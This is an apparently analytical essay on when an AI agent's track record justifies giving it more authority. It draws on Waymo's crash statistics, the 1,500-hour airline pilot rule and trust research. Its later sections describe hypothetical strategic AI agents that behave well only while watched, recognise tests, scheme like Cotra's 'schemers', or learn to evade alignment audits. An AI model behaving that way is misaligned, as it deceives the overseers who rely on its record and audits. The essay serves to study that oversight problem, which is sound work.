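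Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that the comparison with human drivers is unfair, because Waymo's cars are new and full of expensive sensors, while the human fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think the result mostly demonstrates automatic emergency braking. This is a good objection to the claim that Waymo's software drives better than an attentive person in an equally well-equipped car, but a weaker one to letting Waymo operate, since the traffic its cars join does include old cars and distracted drivers.

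Waymo's case therefore answers part of Kalra and Paddock's challenge by showing that a company can collect hundreds of millions of miles. But Waymo collected most of them by running a taxi service, after it already had permission to drive without anyone at the wheel, so the record could not have justified that permission in advance. Waymo calls these figures a retrospective check and says it uses other methods to judge whether its system is ready. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, similarly argues that because nobody builds a car without taking precautions, the useful statistical question is how much safe driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. It concludes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

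### When a million runs are not a million trials

Unlike driving around different cities, a software test may not keep producing new situations. Suppose a company writes 1,000 refund cases and runs its agent on each one 1,000 times, for a total of a million runs. Copies of one model share the same weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If the agent handles a case correctly once, it will probably do so again, and the other 999 runs add little evidence.

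Survey statisticians have the same difficulty when they interview several people from one household. They correct for it with the *design effect*, which for groups of equal size is:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs in each group, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two runs in the same group. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent trials that would give about as much information.

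With 1,000 runs per case and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 500.5, so the million runs are equivalent to about 2,000 independent trials. If all of them are clean, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 1,500 in a million, instead of the three in a million that independent runs would give. At a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 9,900. At a correlation of 1, when runs of the same case always succeed or fail together, it is 1,000, the number of cases the company wrote.

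A clean record gives no information about how correlated the agent's failures are, because there are no failures to compare. The company could estimate the correlation from the agent's smaller mistakes, but severe failures may cluster differently. The cautious choice is to count each case once and ignore repeats.

Instances that share a model can still provide a large sample. If a retailer's forty instances handle refunds for a million unconnected customers, and later customers resemble these, then each refund is a separate trial of the same agent, with the variety coming from the customers. But in practice refunds also arrive in clusters, because one faulty product or one group of fraudsters can produce thousands of similar requests in a week.

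Shared mistakes do more damage when a company uses one copy to check another. Suppose each copy would approve one in 1,000 fraudulent refunds. If their mistakes were independent, both would approve only one in a million. With a correlation of 0.5, both would approve about one in 2,000, so the second copy would only halve the number of frauds that get through.

Programs written by different people share mistakes as well. In an experiment described by Butler and Finelli, the computer scientists Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this partly to some inputs being harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the next is more likely to fail on it too. Two copies of one model face the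 same hard inputs and also have the same weights, so a company has even less reason to assume that they will fail independently.

### What agents can do that employees cannot

Despite these problems, an agent can build up a record much faster than a person. A clerk who decides 50 refunds a day, 230 days a year, will make 460,000 decisions in a 40-year career. That is less than a sixth of the 3 million needed to support a failure rate of one in a million. A thousand instances that each take a minute per refund could make 3 million decisions in just over two days.

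Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that seldom act, because they have few chances to fail. They calculated that if a system acts ten times a second and each test takes a tenth of a second, showing the reliability they wanted would take over a million years. For a system that acts once a month, tests of the same length would take 16 days. They thought the exception had little practical use, since slow systems usually take longer to test and someone has to determine whether each answer is right. An agent that approves a few large contracts a month acts rarely, and a company can run it on simulated contracts around the clock. But writing 3 million different contracts and judging the agent's decision on each is still a far bigger job than running the agent.

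A company could hand the judging to another program, but it would then need to trust that program. By 2011, cheap computing had made enormous simulated tests possible, and Littlewood and Strigini wrote that year that the number of tests had become a less important limit than doubts about the testing equipment and the program that marks the answers. If a company thinks there is a 1 percent chance that its marking program misses a whole class of serious errors, millions more clean results from that program won't reduce that doubt.

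Staged tests can provide stronger evidence from fewer cases. A company can test an agent on thousands of forged court orders, while a human clerk may see one in her career, if any, and her manager can't arrange thousands more to test her. Suppose one refund request in 10,000 includes forged documents, and the agent handles 3,000 varied forgeries without a mistake. The upper limit on its failure rate for forgeries is then about one in 1,000, or one forgery-related failure in 10 million requests overall. Supporting the same claim from ordinary work would take about 30 million requests without such a failure.

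That calculation depends on a good estimate of how often forgeries occur and on staged forgeries that resemble real ones. It also covers only forgeries. A company can stage only the rare cases somebody has thought of, but a long enough ordinary record will eventually include some that nobody anticipated. If the agent recognizes that it is being tested, the 3,000 clean results could be a poor guide to how it treats real forgeries.

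## Logged experience: the 1,500-hour rule for airline pilots

Counting clean cases requires someone to check each one for failures. Many organizations skip this check and count only the amount of experience. Since August 2013, most new airline first officers (copilots) in the United States have needed 1,500 hours of flying. They must also pass tests, but a perfect score does not make up for missing hours.

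### The crash near Buffalo

On the night of February 12, 2009, a Colgan Air flight was approaching Buffalo, New York, on autopilot, and its two pilots did not notice how far the airspeed had dropped. At 131 knots, a device shook the control column to warn them that the wing was about to stall, or lose lift because it met the air at too steep an angle. A pilot should respond by lowering the nose, but the captain pulled it up. A second device then pushed the nose down three times, and he pulled against it. About 27 seconds after the warning, the airplane hit a house. All 49 people on board and one person in the house died.

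The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010) that the captain's response caused the crash. It also blamed both pilots for not monitoring the airspeed and for chatting during the descent, which the rules forbid. It faulted the captain's management of the flight and Colgan's procedures for choosing airspeeds in icy conditions.

Both pilots had well over 1,500 hours that night. The captain had 3,379 and the first officer had 2,244. A 1,500-hour minimum could have made a difference only when Colgan hired them, because the captain had 618 hours at that point and the first officer had 1,470. He would have needed 882 more hours and she would have needed 30. The extra hours probably would not have fixed the captain's weaknesses, since he still had them after flying more than 2,700 hours following his hiring. The NTSB did not attribute the crash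 to a shortage of flying hours in any of its 46 conclusions, which the FAA's website lists as *Colgan Findings* (2022).

They do blame the company for missing signs of poor skill. As his flying hours increased between 1991 and 2007, the captain failed four federal flight tests, passing each one within six weeks of failing it. He had failed three by the time he applied to Colgan, but he mentioned only one. He also did badly on a company check in 2006. Colgan's electronic training records lacked the detail to show the pattern, and the company didn't use all the information it could have obtained about him.

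Colleagues saw little wrong with him on ordinary flights. A first officer who flew with him on the two days before the crash said he handled the airplane well, used his checklists and avoided idle conversation at low altitude. Those flights never required him to recover from a stall.

The first officer's hours had a different limitation. She had worked as a flight instructor around Phoenix, and when Colgan hired her, she had 1,470 hours, only 6 of them in actual instrument conditions, where a pilot cannot fly by looking outside. Minutes before the crash, she told the captain that she had met more ice on her first day of supervised flying at Colgan than in her whole previous career. The NTSB found that ice had not made the airplane hard to control, so her inexperience with it may not have mattered that night. Still, her case shows that total hours can be a poor measure of what a pilot has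 dealt with.

### What the rule requires

The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a pilots' union, and relatives of the people who died lobbied Congress for stricter standards, and Congress passed the Airline Safety and FAA Extension Act in 2010. Until then, regional airlines, which fly smaller aircraft on behalf of the big carriers, commonly hired pilots with as few as 250 hours, according to Perkinson's 2026 article for the union, *How the 1,500-Hour Rule Transformed Airline Safety*.

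The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) implemented the law with *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013). First officers must now hold an airline transport pilot certificate, which previously only captains needed. To get one, a pilot must normally be at least 23 and have logged 1,500 flight hours, including 500 hours of cross-country flying, 250 in command, 100 at night and 75 on instruments.

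Some pilots can qualify at 21 with fewer hours. Military pilots need 750, graduates of approved bachelor's programs in aviation need 1,000, and graduates of approved two-year programs need 1,250. In effect, the FAA treats an aviation degree as equivalent to up to 500 hours of flying. While drafting the rule, the agency wrote that "experience is not measured in flight time alone."

### How new pilots do in airline training

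The most detailed evidence comes from four Pilot Source Studies, which compare new pilots' backgrounds with how they did in training at regional airlines. Researchers recorded whether each pilot completed the training and how many extra sessions they needed. *Pilot Source Study 2018*, by Smith, Smith and colleagues (2020), reviews the earlier three and adds the largest set of records.

| Study | Pilots | When hired | Flying hours of the pilots who did best |
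|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | about 2,200 at six airlines | 2005–2009 | 501–1,000 |
| 2012 | 4,024 at seven other airlines | 2005–2011 | 1,001–1,500 |
| 2015 | 6,734 at 19 airlines | August 2013–summer 2015 | 1,500 or fewer |
| 2018 | 9,776 at five airlines | summer 2015–fall 2018 | 1,500 or fewer |

The two studies from before the rule had conflicting results. Pilots with 501 to 1,000 hours needed the least extra training in the 2010 study but more than others in the 2012 study. In both later studies, pilots with more than 1,500 hours did worse than those with fewer. Regional airlines often cite this result. The Regional Airline Association's *Mind the Gap*, for example, stresses that pilots did better when they were closer to graduation in both years and hours.

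This doesn't mean that flying more makes pilots worse, because the two groups also differed in their training. Since 2013, airlines have been able to hire pilots with fewer than 1,500 hours only if those pilots have a military background or an approved aviation degree. The low-hour pilots in the later studies therefore had unusually structured training, and many had finished it recently. The high-hour group included people starting a second career, who might not have been in a classroom for years. Smith and colleagues also cite a 2016 study of one airline, which found that pilots did better in training if they had flown recently.

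The later studies can't compare 300 hours with 1,500 either, because airlines could no longer hire people with 300. The earlier ones could, but an airline may have hired someone with 300 hours because the applicant was impressive in other ways.

The data also have weaknesses. Pilots reported their own hours, sometimes as estimates and sometimes months before the airline hired them. The Aviation Accreditation Board International, the organization behind the studies, accredits university flight programs, and graduates of those programs were among the best performers in three of the four studies. The board therefore had an interest in the results, though that doesn't make them wrong.

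The studies also measure success in training rather than safety. A pilot who needs two extra simulator sessions may be safe after them. Still, the Colgan captain's history suggests that repeated trouble in training is worth taking seriously. The studies give little reason to think that a pilot with 3,000 hours will learn an airline's procedures better than one with 1,200, but they don't show that 250 hours are enough.

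### Deaths before and after

Accident rates would be more relevant, but they are hard to relate to a pilot's hours. A researcher would need the hours of both pilots who crashed and pilots who didn't, and airline crashes are too rare for fine comparisons. Pilots with more hours also tend to be older and to fly different aircraft on different routes. Each pilot shares the cockpit with someone whose experience matters too. The high-hour group also excludes pilots who died earlier in their careers.

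Defenders of the rule instead compare airline deaths before and after it. Perkinson reports nearly 1,100 deaths in US airline accidents during the 20 years before the rule, and a 99.8 percent drop in the fatality rate between 2010 and 2024. Such a large drop is very unlikely to be chance, but the rule cannot explain all of it. To prevent 99.8 percent of deaths alone, the rule would have had to prevent nearly every fatal accident of those 20 years, but both pilots in one of them, the Colgan crash, already had more than 1,500 hours.

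The dates are another problem. Perkinson counts from 2010, when Congress passed the law, but airlines did not have to comply with the new hour requirement until August 2013. About three of the safe years credited to the rule came before it applied. The period also ends just before two accidents in 2025, which Perkinson mentions. That year, Senator Tammy Duckworth referred to "the first major deadly commercial crash in more than a decade" in *Duckworth Announces Opposition to Bryan Bedford's Nomination to be FAA Administrator*. Because Congress acted after a run of crashes, some improvement was likely even if the law did nothing.

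Other reforms arrived at about the same time. The 2010 act also covered pilots' records, limits on working hours, and training to recover from a loss of control. In November 2013, the FAA issued *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013), which required airlines to train pilots in stall recovery and monitoring, and to provide remedial training. These measures directly address failures the NTSB found at Colgan. If fewer airliners now stall on approach, better stall training is at least as plausible an explanation as the extra hours, and the before-and-after figures can't be used to separate their effects.

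### The union, the airlines and the rule in 2026

Apart from the fatality figures, ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, argues that passengers shouldn't have to put up with on-the-job training in an airliner. That is reasonable, since the first officer has to be able to land if the captain collapses. But many of a young pilot's logged hours are in small propeller airplanes, often while teaching beginners, and an airline's first officer has to learn a different aircraft and how to work in a crew. The Colgan first officer listed no experience with turbine-powered airplanes when she applied.

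Regional airlines argue that structured training could replace some of the hours. Republic Airways asked the FAA to let graduates of its own academy qualify with 750 hours, as military pilots can. The FAA refused in 2022. Good Morning America's *Senate confirms Bryan Bedford FAA administrator* quotes the agency as saying that even "if a reduction in hours was appropriate," an exemption wasn't the right way to do it. This objection was partly procedural, so it did not settle whether Republic's graduates would have been as safe.

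Each side also has money at stake, because pilots can demand higher pay from airlines when there are fewer of them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reports in *Aviation Workforce* (2026) that average pay for first-year first officers at regional airlines rose from about $52 an hour in 2021 to about $93 in 2024. Airlines were short of pilots for much of that time.

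The shortage has since eased. The FAA issued 9,513 new airline transport pilot certificates in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2017, and the airlines GAO interviewed said a lack of pilots was not limiting their schedules. The easing weakens the argument that airlines need relief from the rule, though retirements could bring a shortage back. It is not evidence about whether the rule makes flying safer.

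Bryan Bedford, who ran Republic when it sought the exemption, has led the FAA since 2025. In 2014 he called the rule "largely inflexible and arbitrary", according to Plane & Pilot's *Bedford Confirmed to Lead FAA Amid Turmoil*. During his confirmation he would not promise to keep it. Perkinson reports that Bedford has since told senators he supports 1,500 hours together with structured training.

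The rule remained in force in April 2026, when GAO published its report. Congress had ordered the FAA to set requirements by November 2024 for an "Enhanced Qualification Program". Under this program, airlines would give standardized training to pilots seeking the reduced-hour certificate before they start the job. In February 2026, the FAA told GAO that it had written the requirements but had no date for issuing them. SkyWest has obtained approval to run scheduled flights on 30-seat jets through a subsidiary that operates under the rules for commuter airlines. ALPA regards this arrangement as a way around the hour requirement.

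### What the hours may stand for

A high total of hours could be a good sign because it roughly reflects how many different situations the pilot has met. The required hours at night and on instruments are meant to make it a better measure of that variety. But an instructor in Arizona can meet all the minimums without ever seeing ice on a wing, and her thousandth hour over the same desert adds much less than her tenth.

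Requiring 1,500 hours also gives weak pilots time to drop out. Suppose one beginner in ten is weak, and during every 100 hours of flying 10 percent of the weak pilots quit or fail, compared with 2 percent of the others. After 1,500 hours, only about 3 percent of those still flying will be weak, even if nobody has improved. But this works only if failure has consequences. The Colgan captain repeatedly failed tests but passed them soon afterward, so he stayed in the profession.

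An airline that wants to identify weak pilots can look directly at their test failures. In the 2018 study, airlines had this information for three-quarters of the pilots, and 7.5 percent of those pilots had failed more than two federal tests. The Colgan captain had failed three before Colgan hired him. Fewer past failures also helped predict success in training.

If logged hours neither expose pilots to varied situations nor weed out weaker pilots, the hours are mostly repetition. Practice keeps a person's skills fresh, but it can also make bad habits permanent.

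For training inside an airline, the FAA accepts the argument for testing skill instead of counting hours, and an approved program may replace set hours of instruction with proof of proficiency. But tests have their own weaknesses. A candidate can often retake one until he passes, and it can include only the emergencies that the examiner thought of. Supervisors also tend to lower their standards when they would otherwise have to dismiss someone, as Schmidt and Hunter observed of job tryouts. An airline that is desperate for pilots cannot lower the 1,500-hour requirement in the same way, which is a good reason to keep some minimum even if 1,500 hours is the wrong one.

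### Thresholds for vehicles and AI agents

California now uses minimum distances in deciding when companies may run self-driving vehicles. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new regulations on April 28, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. A manufacturer must test first with a safety driver in the vehicle and then without one before it can apply to offer a commercial service. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* puts the minimum for each phase at 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

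A light vehicle therefore needs at least 100,000 test miles before driverless commercial service, and a heavy one needs at least a million. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, adds that 200,000 of the heavy vehicle's miles must be in California. Like the night hours required of pilots, this requirement guards against a large total that leaves out the conditions that matter.

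A record of 50,000 miles is very weak statistical proof of safety. By Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate, an average driver would have about an 83 percent chance of covering that distance without an injury crash, and a system four times as dangerous would still have a 47 percent chance. During the first phase, the safety driver may also prevent crashes that the system would have caused.

The distance makes more sense as a minimum amount of practice than as the main evidence of safety. California also requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. The miles can supply some of that evidence, and they give engineers a chance to notice awkward merges and confusing roadworks before the public encounters them. The DMV can revoke a permit if testing or deployment poses an unreasonable risk, though Covington notes that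 the regulations don't define "unreasonable risk".

A pilot may still learn something in her 900th hour, but an AI agent that runs on a fixed model version and keeps no memory between tasks is no more skilled at its 900th refund than at its first. The 20 sessions in Sato's scheme can therefore give the company evidence about such an agent without training it. If the developer corrects faults along the way, the agent improves, but the early sessions are then evidence about a version the company no longer uses.

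The count alone does not weed out bad agents either. If the company records only the total, an agent can reach 250 cases with a dozen serious mistakes among them. Someone has to decide beforehand which failures will restart the count and which will end the trial. Otherwise, the company will repeat Colgan's mistake with its captain by letting experience accumulate while losing track of failures.

The company can be much stricter than the FAA about variety. It can require that 250 refund cases include, say, 40 disputed charges, 30 requests in a language other than English and 20 attempts at fraud. Without such quotas, a team in a hurry can meet the threshold with the easiest cases, just as a pilot can build hours by flying circles in good weather. The shortcut is even more tempting with an agent, because it can finish 250 easy cases in a morning.

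A minimum number of days helps a company catch mistakes that become visible only later, for example when a customer disputes a charge at the end of the month or an auditor reviews the quarter. An agent that handles 10,000 refunds in a day may build a long record before any mistakes have had time to surface. Waiting 60 days gives them that time, but a 60-day trial is little better than none if the agent handles only three refunds. A company that uses a threshold should therefore require a minimum number of cases of each important kind, then wait long enough after the last one for complaints to arrive.

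## Ability, benevolence and integrity: what a record of behavior can show

A company that checks every refund an agent handles, includes plenty of hard cases and waits for complaints will learn how well the agent does the job, but less about why it behaves well. A bookkeeper can be excellent with figures and still steal once nobody audits the books. A company that plans to stop checking therefore needs evidence about the agent's character, or whatever an AI agent has instead of character.

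### Three parts of trustworthiness

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The person who trusts expects the other party to do something important, and accepts the risk whether or not she can monitor or control that party. By this definition, a manager who reviews every refund before it goes out is hardly trusting the agent.

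Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from predictability. A boss who always punishes people who bring him bad news is predictable, but his employees won't risk giving him any.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman trace trust to three qualities of the person being trusted. *Ability* is the skills and other characteristics that give someone influence "within some specific domain", so a good tax accountant may still be bad at dealing with an angry client. *Benevolence* is how far others believe the person wants "to do good to the trustor, aside from an egocentric profit motive". Their example is a mentor who helps a younger colleague without being required to or rewarded for it. *Integrity* is the perception that the person "adheres to a set of principles that the trustor finds acceptable". Someone who puts profit first in everything is consistent, but has integrity in this sense only for people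 who accept that principle.

Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary separately. A mentor may know the company well and keep her word, yet report a colleague's private admission of a mistake because that is best for the company. Another may mean well but do damage because she doesn't know what to share with whom. Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter most early on, since a newcomer can learn about it from other people. Benevolence takes longer to judge because it shows mainly in how someone treats you.

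Colquitt, Scott and LePine (2007), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity*, tested the model on 132 samples of adults in work settings. Trust correlated at .67 with ability, .63 with benevolence and .62 with integrity. The three ratings also correlated with one another, at between .62 and .68, so the study estimated the separate contribution of each. When the other two ratings stayed the same, a rise of one standard deviation in ability predicted a rise of .39 of a standard deviation in trust, compared with .26 for benevolence and .15 for integrity.

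These figures describe what makes people trust each other, which may differ from what should. Many of the surveys asked one person for all the ratings, which can inflate the correlations. Colquitt and colleagues suspect that respondents also have trouble distinguishing the three qualities. If so, a manager who is impressed by an agent's skill may also assume it has good intentions. People are often poor judges of honesty. In *Do Not Tell Me More; You Are Honest*, participants who guessed whether contestants had behaved honestly were right 47 percent of the time, no better than chance.

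### Why one theft outweighs many honest days

The psychologists Reeder and Brewer proposed in 1979 that people judge skill and honesty in opposite ways. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) explains why. People assume that a skilled person can perform well or badly, depending on effort and circumstances, while an unskilled person can only perform badly. They therefore treat one success, such as a home run, as strong evidence of skill, and one failure as weak evidence against it. People also assume that an honest person never cheats, while a dishonest person cheats or behaves well depending on which is more useful. They therefore treat one honest act as weak evidence of honesty, and one theft as strong evidence against it, even if the thief steals nothing for the next year.

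This is a theory of how people judge others, and it has held up fairly well. *Evolutionary Influences on Attribution and Affect* rates its predictions as more precise than those of rival theories. In experiments by Reeder and others, participants thought a very dishonest person would try to act honestly for a reward more readily than a very honest person would try to act dishonestly.

The pattern changes when traits and behavior are moderate. In *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly*, Rusconi, Sacchi and colleagues (2017) asked Italian and American participants about such cases. Participants thought a fair person was more likely to behave unfairly than an unfair person was to behave fairly. The researchers suggest that this is self-protection, since it is safer to expect an occasional lapse from a decent person than kindness from a nasty one. A small lapse is therefore less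 damning than the embezzlement example suggests. A manager might reasonably forgive an agent that once rounded a figure in its own favor, but not one that also deleted the log afterward.

### Apology, denial and the same wrong tax return

Kim and colleagues tested how this asymmetry affects attempts to regain trust. They asked 200 students to play a manager hiring a senior tax accountant and showed them a video of a job interview. The recruiter told the applicant that, according to her references, she had once filed a return that understated a client's capital gains. Half the students heard that she hadn't known the tax rules well enough, and half that she had done it deliberately. She then either took full responsibility and apologized, or denied it and blamed office politics.

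A second experiment with 444 students added a ruling by the state accountancy board, which found her either guilty or innocent. The students rated her integrity from 1 to 7.

| Alleged reason for the wrong return | Her response | Integrity rating, allegation unproven | Integrity rating, board finds her guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor knowledge of tax rules | Apology | 5.32 | 4.60 |
| Poor knowledge of tax rules | Denial | 4.27 | 2.62 |
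| Deliberate | Apology | 2.73 | 2.63 |
| Deliberate | Denial | 4.39 | 2.72 |

An apology worked better than a denial when the accusation was ignorance, but a denial worked better when it was dishonesty. An apology admits the fault, and people think that a person can fix her ignorance but that cheating reveals who she is.

The results for proven dishonesty are more troubling, because students rated the applicant's integrity about the same whether she had admitted cheating or lied about it. They were less willing to hire her after the lie, though, with an average score of 2.82 out of 7 after a denial and 4.07 after an apology. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Silence Speaks Volumes*, found in two further laboratory studies that silence has the same weakness as an apology after dishonesty, and the same weakness as a denial after incompetence.

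These students were judging a stranger on video, so the results may not hold for colleagues who have worked together for years. But the experiments show how much the students' judgments depended on the explanation, because the wrong tax return was the same in every version. A company faces the same uncertainty about the explanation whenever an agent does something harmful. If an agent pays a supplier twice, it may have misread the invoice, or it may have learned that paying quickly earns a better score. Repeated runs with and without the reward for speed could help the company tell which.

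### What a hundred successes prove

Bayes' rule shows when the intuitions about skill and honesty are justified. To compare two explanations of an observation, divide the chance of seeing it under one explanation by the chance of seeing it under the other. The result is the *likelihood ratio*, and it tells you how far to change your mind:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

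Suppose a good mechanic can repair a difficult fault 60 percent of the time and a bad one 1 percent of the time. Suppose an honest mechanic returns cash left in a car 99 percent of the time, and a dishonest one returns it 80 percent of the time because he is afraid of getting caught.

| Observation | Chance if good or honest | Chance if bad or dishonest | Odds that the observation gives |
|---|---|---|---|
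| Repairs the fault | 60% | 1% | 60 to 1 for a good mechanic |
| Fails to repair it | 40% | 99% | 2.5 to 1 for a bad mechanic |
| Returns the cash | 99% | 80% | 1.2 to 1 for an honest mechanic |
| Keeps the cash | 1% | 20% | 20 to 1 for a dishonest mechanic |

I made these numbers up to match the theory, but they show what the theory depends on. If the repair is easy, a bad mechanic will manage it too, so success proves little. A dishonest mechanic who is sure that nobody knows about the cash might return it only 10 percent of the time, and returning it would then favor honesty by about 10 to 1.

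A record of 100 consecutive successes is strong evidence of skill. An agent that succeeds 99 percent of the time has about a 37 percent chance of producing that record, while an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time has a chance of about 1 in 38,000. The better agent is therefore about 14,000 times as likely to produce it. A manager who initially thought she was 100 times as likely to have the weaker agent should, after seeing the record, be more than 99 percent sure that she has the better one.

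A strategic agent behaves well only while that serves some other aim. It succeeds at 99 percent of routine refunds, just as a well-meaning agent does, because it has nothing to gain by bungling them. The likelihood ratio for each refund is therefore 1, and the combined ratio stays at 1 however many refunds the agent handles. A manager who initially thought there was a 10 percent chance that the agent was strategic should still think so.

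That is the worst case, and a real strategic agent might be clumsier. If it also misbehaved in one routine case in 1,000, and the company noticed every time, a well-meaning agent would be about 20 times as likely as the strategic one to complete 3,000 cases without misconduct. Routine records can therefore help rule out careless schemers, but not an agent that waits for a better opportunity.

### Observations that separate the two

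A company learns about motives from situations in which a well-meaning agent and a strategic one would probably act differently. The most useful are those in which misconduct would help the agent and nobody seems to be watching. For example, a company might tell a purchasing agent to get the lowest price, then leave a supplier's confidential cost figures where the agent can open them and sees no sign that access is logged.

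Suppose a well-meaning agent leaves the figures alone 99 percent of the time and a strategic one 20 percent of the time. One clean result then favors the well-meaning agent by about 5 to 1. If the tests are independent, five clean results in different tests of this kind favor it by about 3,000 to 1. The manager's suspicion should then fall from 10 percent to about 1 in 27,000, a drop that a million routine refunds could not produce.

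But this works only if the strategic agent doesn't suspect that it is being tested. If it suspects a test nine times in ten, and behaves as well as the well-meaning agent when it does, the same five clean results should lower the manager's suspicion only to about 7 percent. A single failure should still raise it from 10 percent to about 50.

Admitted mistakes can be good evidence too, if the company probably would not have found them itself. Reporting an error already visible in the monthly accounts shows little about an agent's candor. A company can test for candor by planting a few errors in the agent's own earlier work and counting how many it reports. But if the company demotes agents for every mistake they admit, and chooses or trains later agents on those results, it will favor agents that keep quiet, much as the reactions of Kim's students would have discouraged the accountant from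 admitting fault.

Refusals can also be informative if the agent gives something up by refusing, though such a sacrifice is hard to define for software that owns nothing. Usually the closest equivalent is failing to finish its task. Suppose an agent has to reconcile the month's accounts and comes across an administrator's password that would let it finish. If it reports the password and leaves the job incomplete, it has given up a result it was instructed to pursue. That is good evidence that the agent doesn't care only about finishing. But an agent that cares more about promotion would do the same, because it would sacrifice one month's accounts for a reputation for caution.

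### The child who hires a chief executive

All these tests assume that the company can tell good conduct from bad. *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) uses an analogy about an employer who often can't. An eight-year-old inherits a company worth $1 trillion and has no trusted adult to help. The child has to hire someone to run the company, manage the money and make the decisions a parent would make, such as where the child lives and when to see the dentist. The child has no résumés or references to go on and must invent an interview or work trial to choose between applicants. A great many people apply because the child is so rich.

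Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* describes three kinds of applicant. Saints want to help, sycophants want to please the child now even if that does harm later, and schemers want money and power for themselves. If the child asks for a business plan, a saint will offer one she believes in, a sycophant one the child likes, and a schemer whichever gets him the job. An eight-year-old can't tell which plan is best, so a longer trial just gives all three more chances to impress.

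Sycophants are easier to catch than schemers. The child could ask for something harmful but tempting, such as spending the whole budget on a theme park, and see who objects. But a schemer may object too, if he realizes the child is looking for someone who will.

Cotra's analogy is about models more capable than the people who train them. A manager supervising a refund agent is in a much better position than the child in the analogy. She understands refunds, can read the logs, and can run the same agent through a hundred different trials in which it doesn't remember the previous ones. The analogy fits better as agents take on work their managers can't judge, such as designing a new drug or rewriting the company's security software.

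The analogy also leaves out how models are made. The child's applicants arrive with their motives already formed, while a developer shapes a model's behavior through training. This could make the problem easier, because the developer can try to make a saint instead of having to find one. It could also make the problem worse, because people who reward the answers they like best during training may end up making a sycophant.

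### Whether a model can have integrity at all

Cotra's applicants are people, so the child can at least assume that each of them wants something. People disagree about whether a language model wants anything. Mayer and colleagues limited their definition of trust to parties whom the trustor perceives "to act and react with volition". A manager can therefore trust an agent, in their sense, simply because it seems to her to have a will of its own, whether or not she is right to trust it.

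One view is that benevolence and integrity are stable dispositions that a model can have without having feelings. On this view, an agent has integrity if it sticks to certain principles across many situations, including unfamiliar ones and ones where breaking them would be advantageous. A company can test whether an agent does this. An agent that refuses to falsify an invoice should also refuse to falsify a delivery note, whether the request comes from a customer or a director, in English or in Spanish.

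The opposing view is that people project these qualities onto software. A model trained on human writing can sound like a conscientious employee because conscientious employees wrote some of that text, and readers then imagine the character behind the words. If a slight change in the instructions makes the same model behave carelessly, the manager was relying on the instructions rather than on the model's character.

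The dispute has limited bearing on a promotion decision, because a company mainly needs to know whether the agent's good conduct will continue under wider authority. A reliable pattern of conduct is enough for that, whatever causes it. But the projection view gives a good reason to distrust an agent's own account of its values. An agent's statement that it would never misuse a password is weak evidence, because a well-meaning agent, a strategic one and a mere imitation of an honest employee would all say it.

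Benevolence fits a model less well than integrity does. Mayer and colleagues describe it as an attachment to a particular person, who discovers it over time. An instance that starts each morning with no memory of its manager has no such attachment to her. It is also unclear whom a refund agent should be benevolent toward. An agent that is too kind to customers will give away the company's money, while one that is too loyal to the company may deny customers what they are owed. A company would do better to write down the principles it wants the agent to follow and test whether it does.

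### Evidence from outside the record

Developers can look for the reasons behind a model's honesty more directly than an employer can with a bookkeeper. In an *alignment audit*, investigators look for aims that the developer didn't intend. They may stage tempting situations, read the model's written reasoning, or search its training data for the source of strange behavior. *Interpretability* researchers study the calculations inside the model, for instance to find patterns of activity that appear when it says something false. Some developers now describe this work in *system cards*, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks.

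*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* explains why such evidence might be needed even if models behave well. The essay describes current models as quite well aligned but raises concerns about future ones. It treats faults that show up plainly in behavior as the easy case, because developers can detect them and train them away. Developers haven't fully solved even that case, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed. But a model whose bad aims never show in tests would be harder to deal with, and an audit of its internal workings could provide evidence that a longer record couldn't.

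An audit's value depends on how often it detects real problems. Suppose an audit catches 70 percent of strategic models and wrongly accuses 10 percent of well-meaning ones. A clean result is then three times as likely from a well-meaning model as from a strategic one, so a manager who saw a 10 percent chance that her model was strategic should lower that to about 4 percent. She learns far more from this than she would from another thousand routine refunds, but she would still want much more confidence before letting an agent move $10 million unchecked.

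Nobody knows how often auditors would detect a strategic model, because nobody has a collection of models that became strategic without being trained to. Developers can train a model to have a hidden aim and see whether auditors find it, but a planted aim may be easier to find than one that arose by accident. Interpretability is also limited, because researchers can so far explain only part of what happens inside a large model, and a pattern that appears when a model lies may also appear when it reads a novel about a liar.

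Audits also become less reliable if developers train models to pass them. Suppose a developer finds a worrying pattern, retrains the model, and gets a clean result on the second audit. The retraining may have removed the bad aim, or it may have taught the model to pursue the same aim in a way that the audit doesn't detect. One precaution is to keep some tests out of the retraining and use them only for the final decision.

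## Whose record is it? Copies, new instances and model updates

A retrained model may pass its second audit, but it is no longer the model that earned the track record. People change too, but a company can replace an agent's judgment in an afternoon and leave its authority in place, roughly as if a bookkeeper came back from a weekend with someone else's judgment and kept her signing limit.

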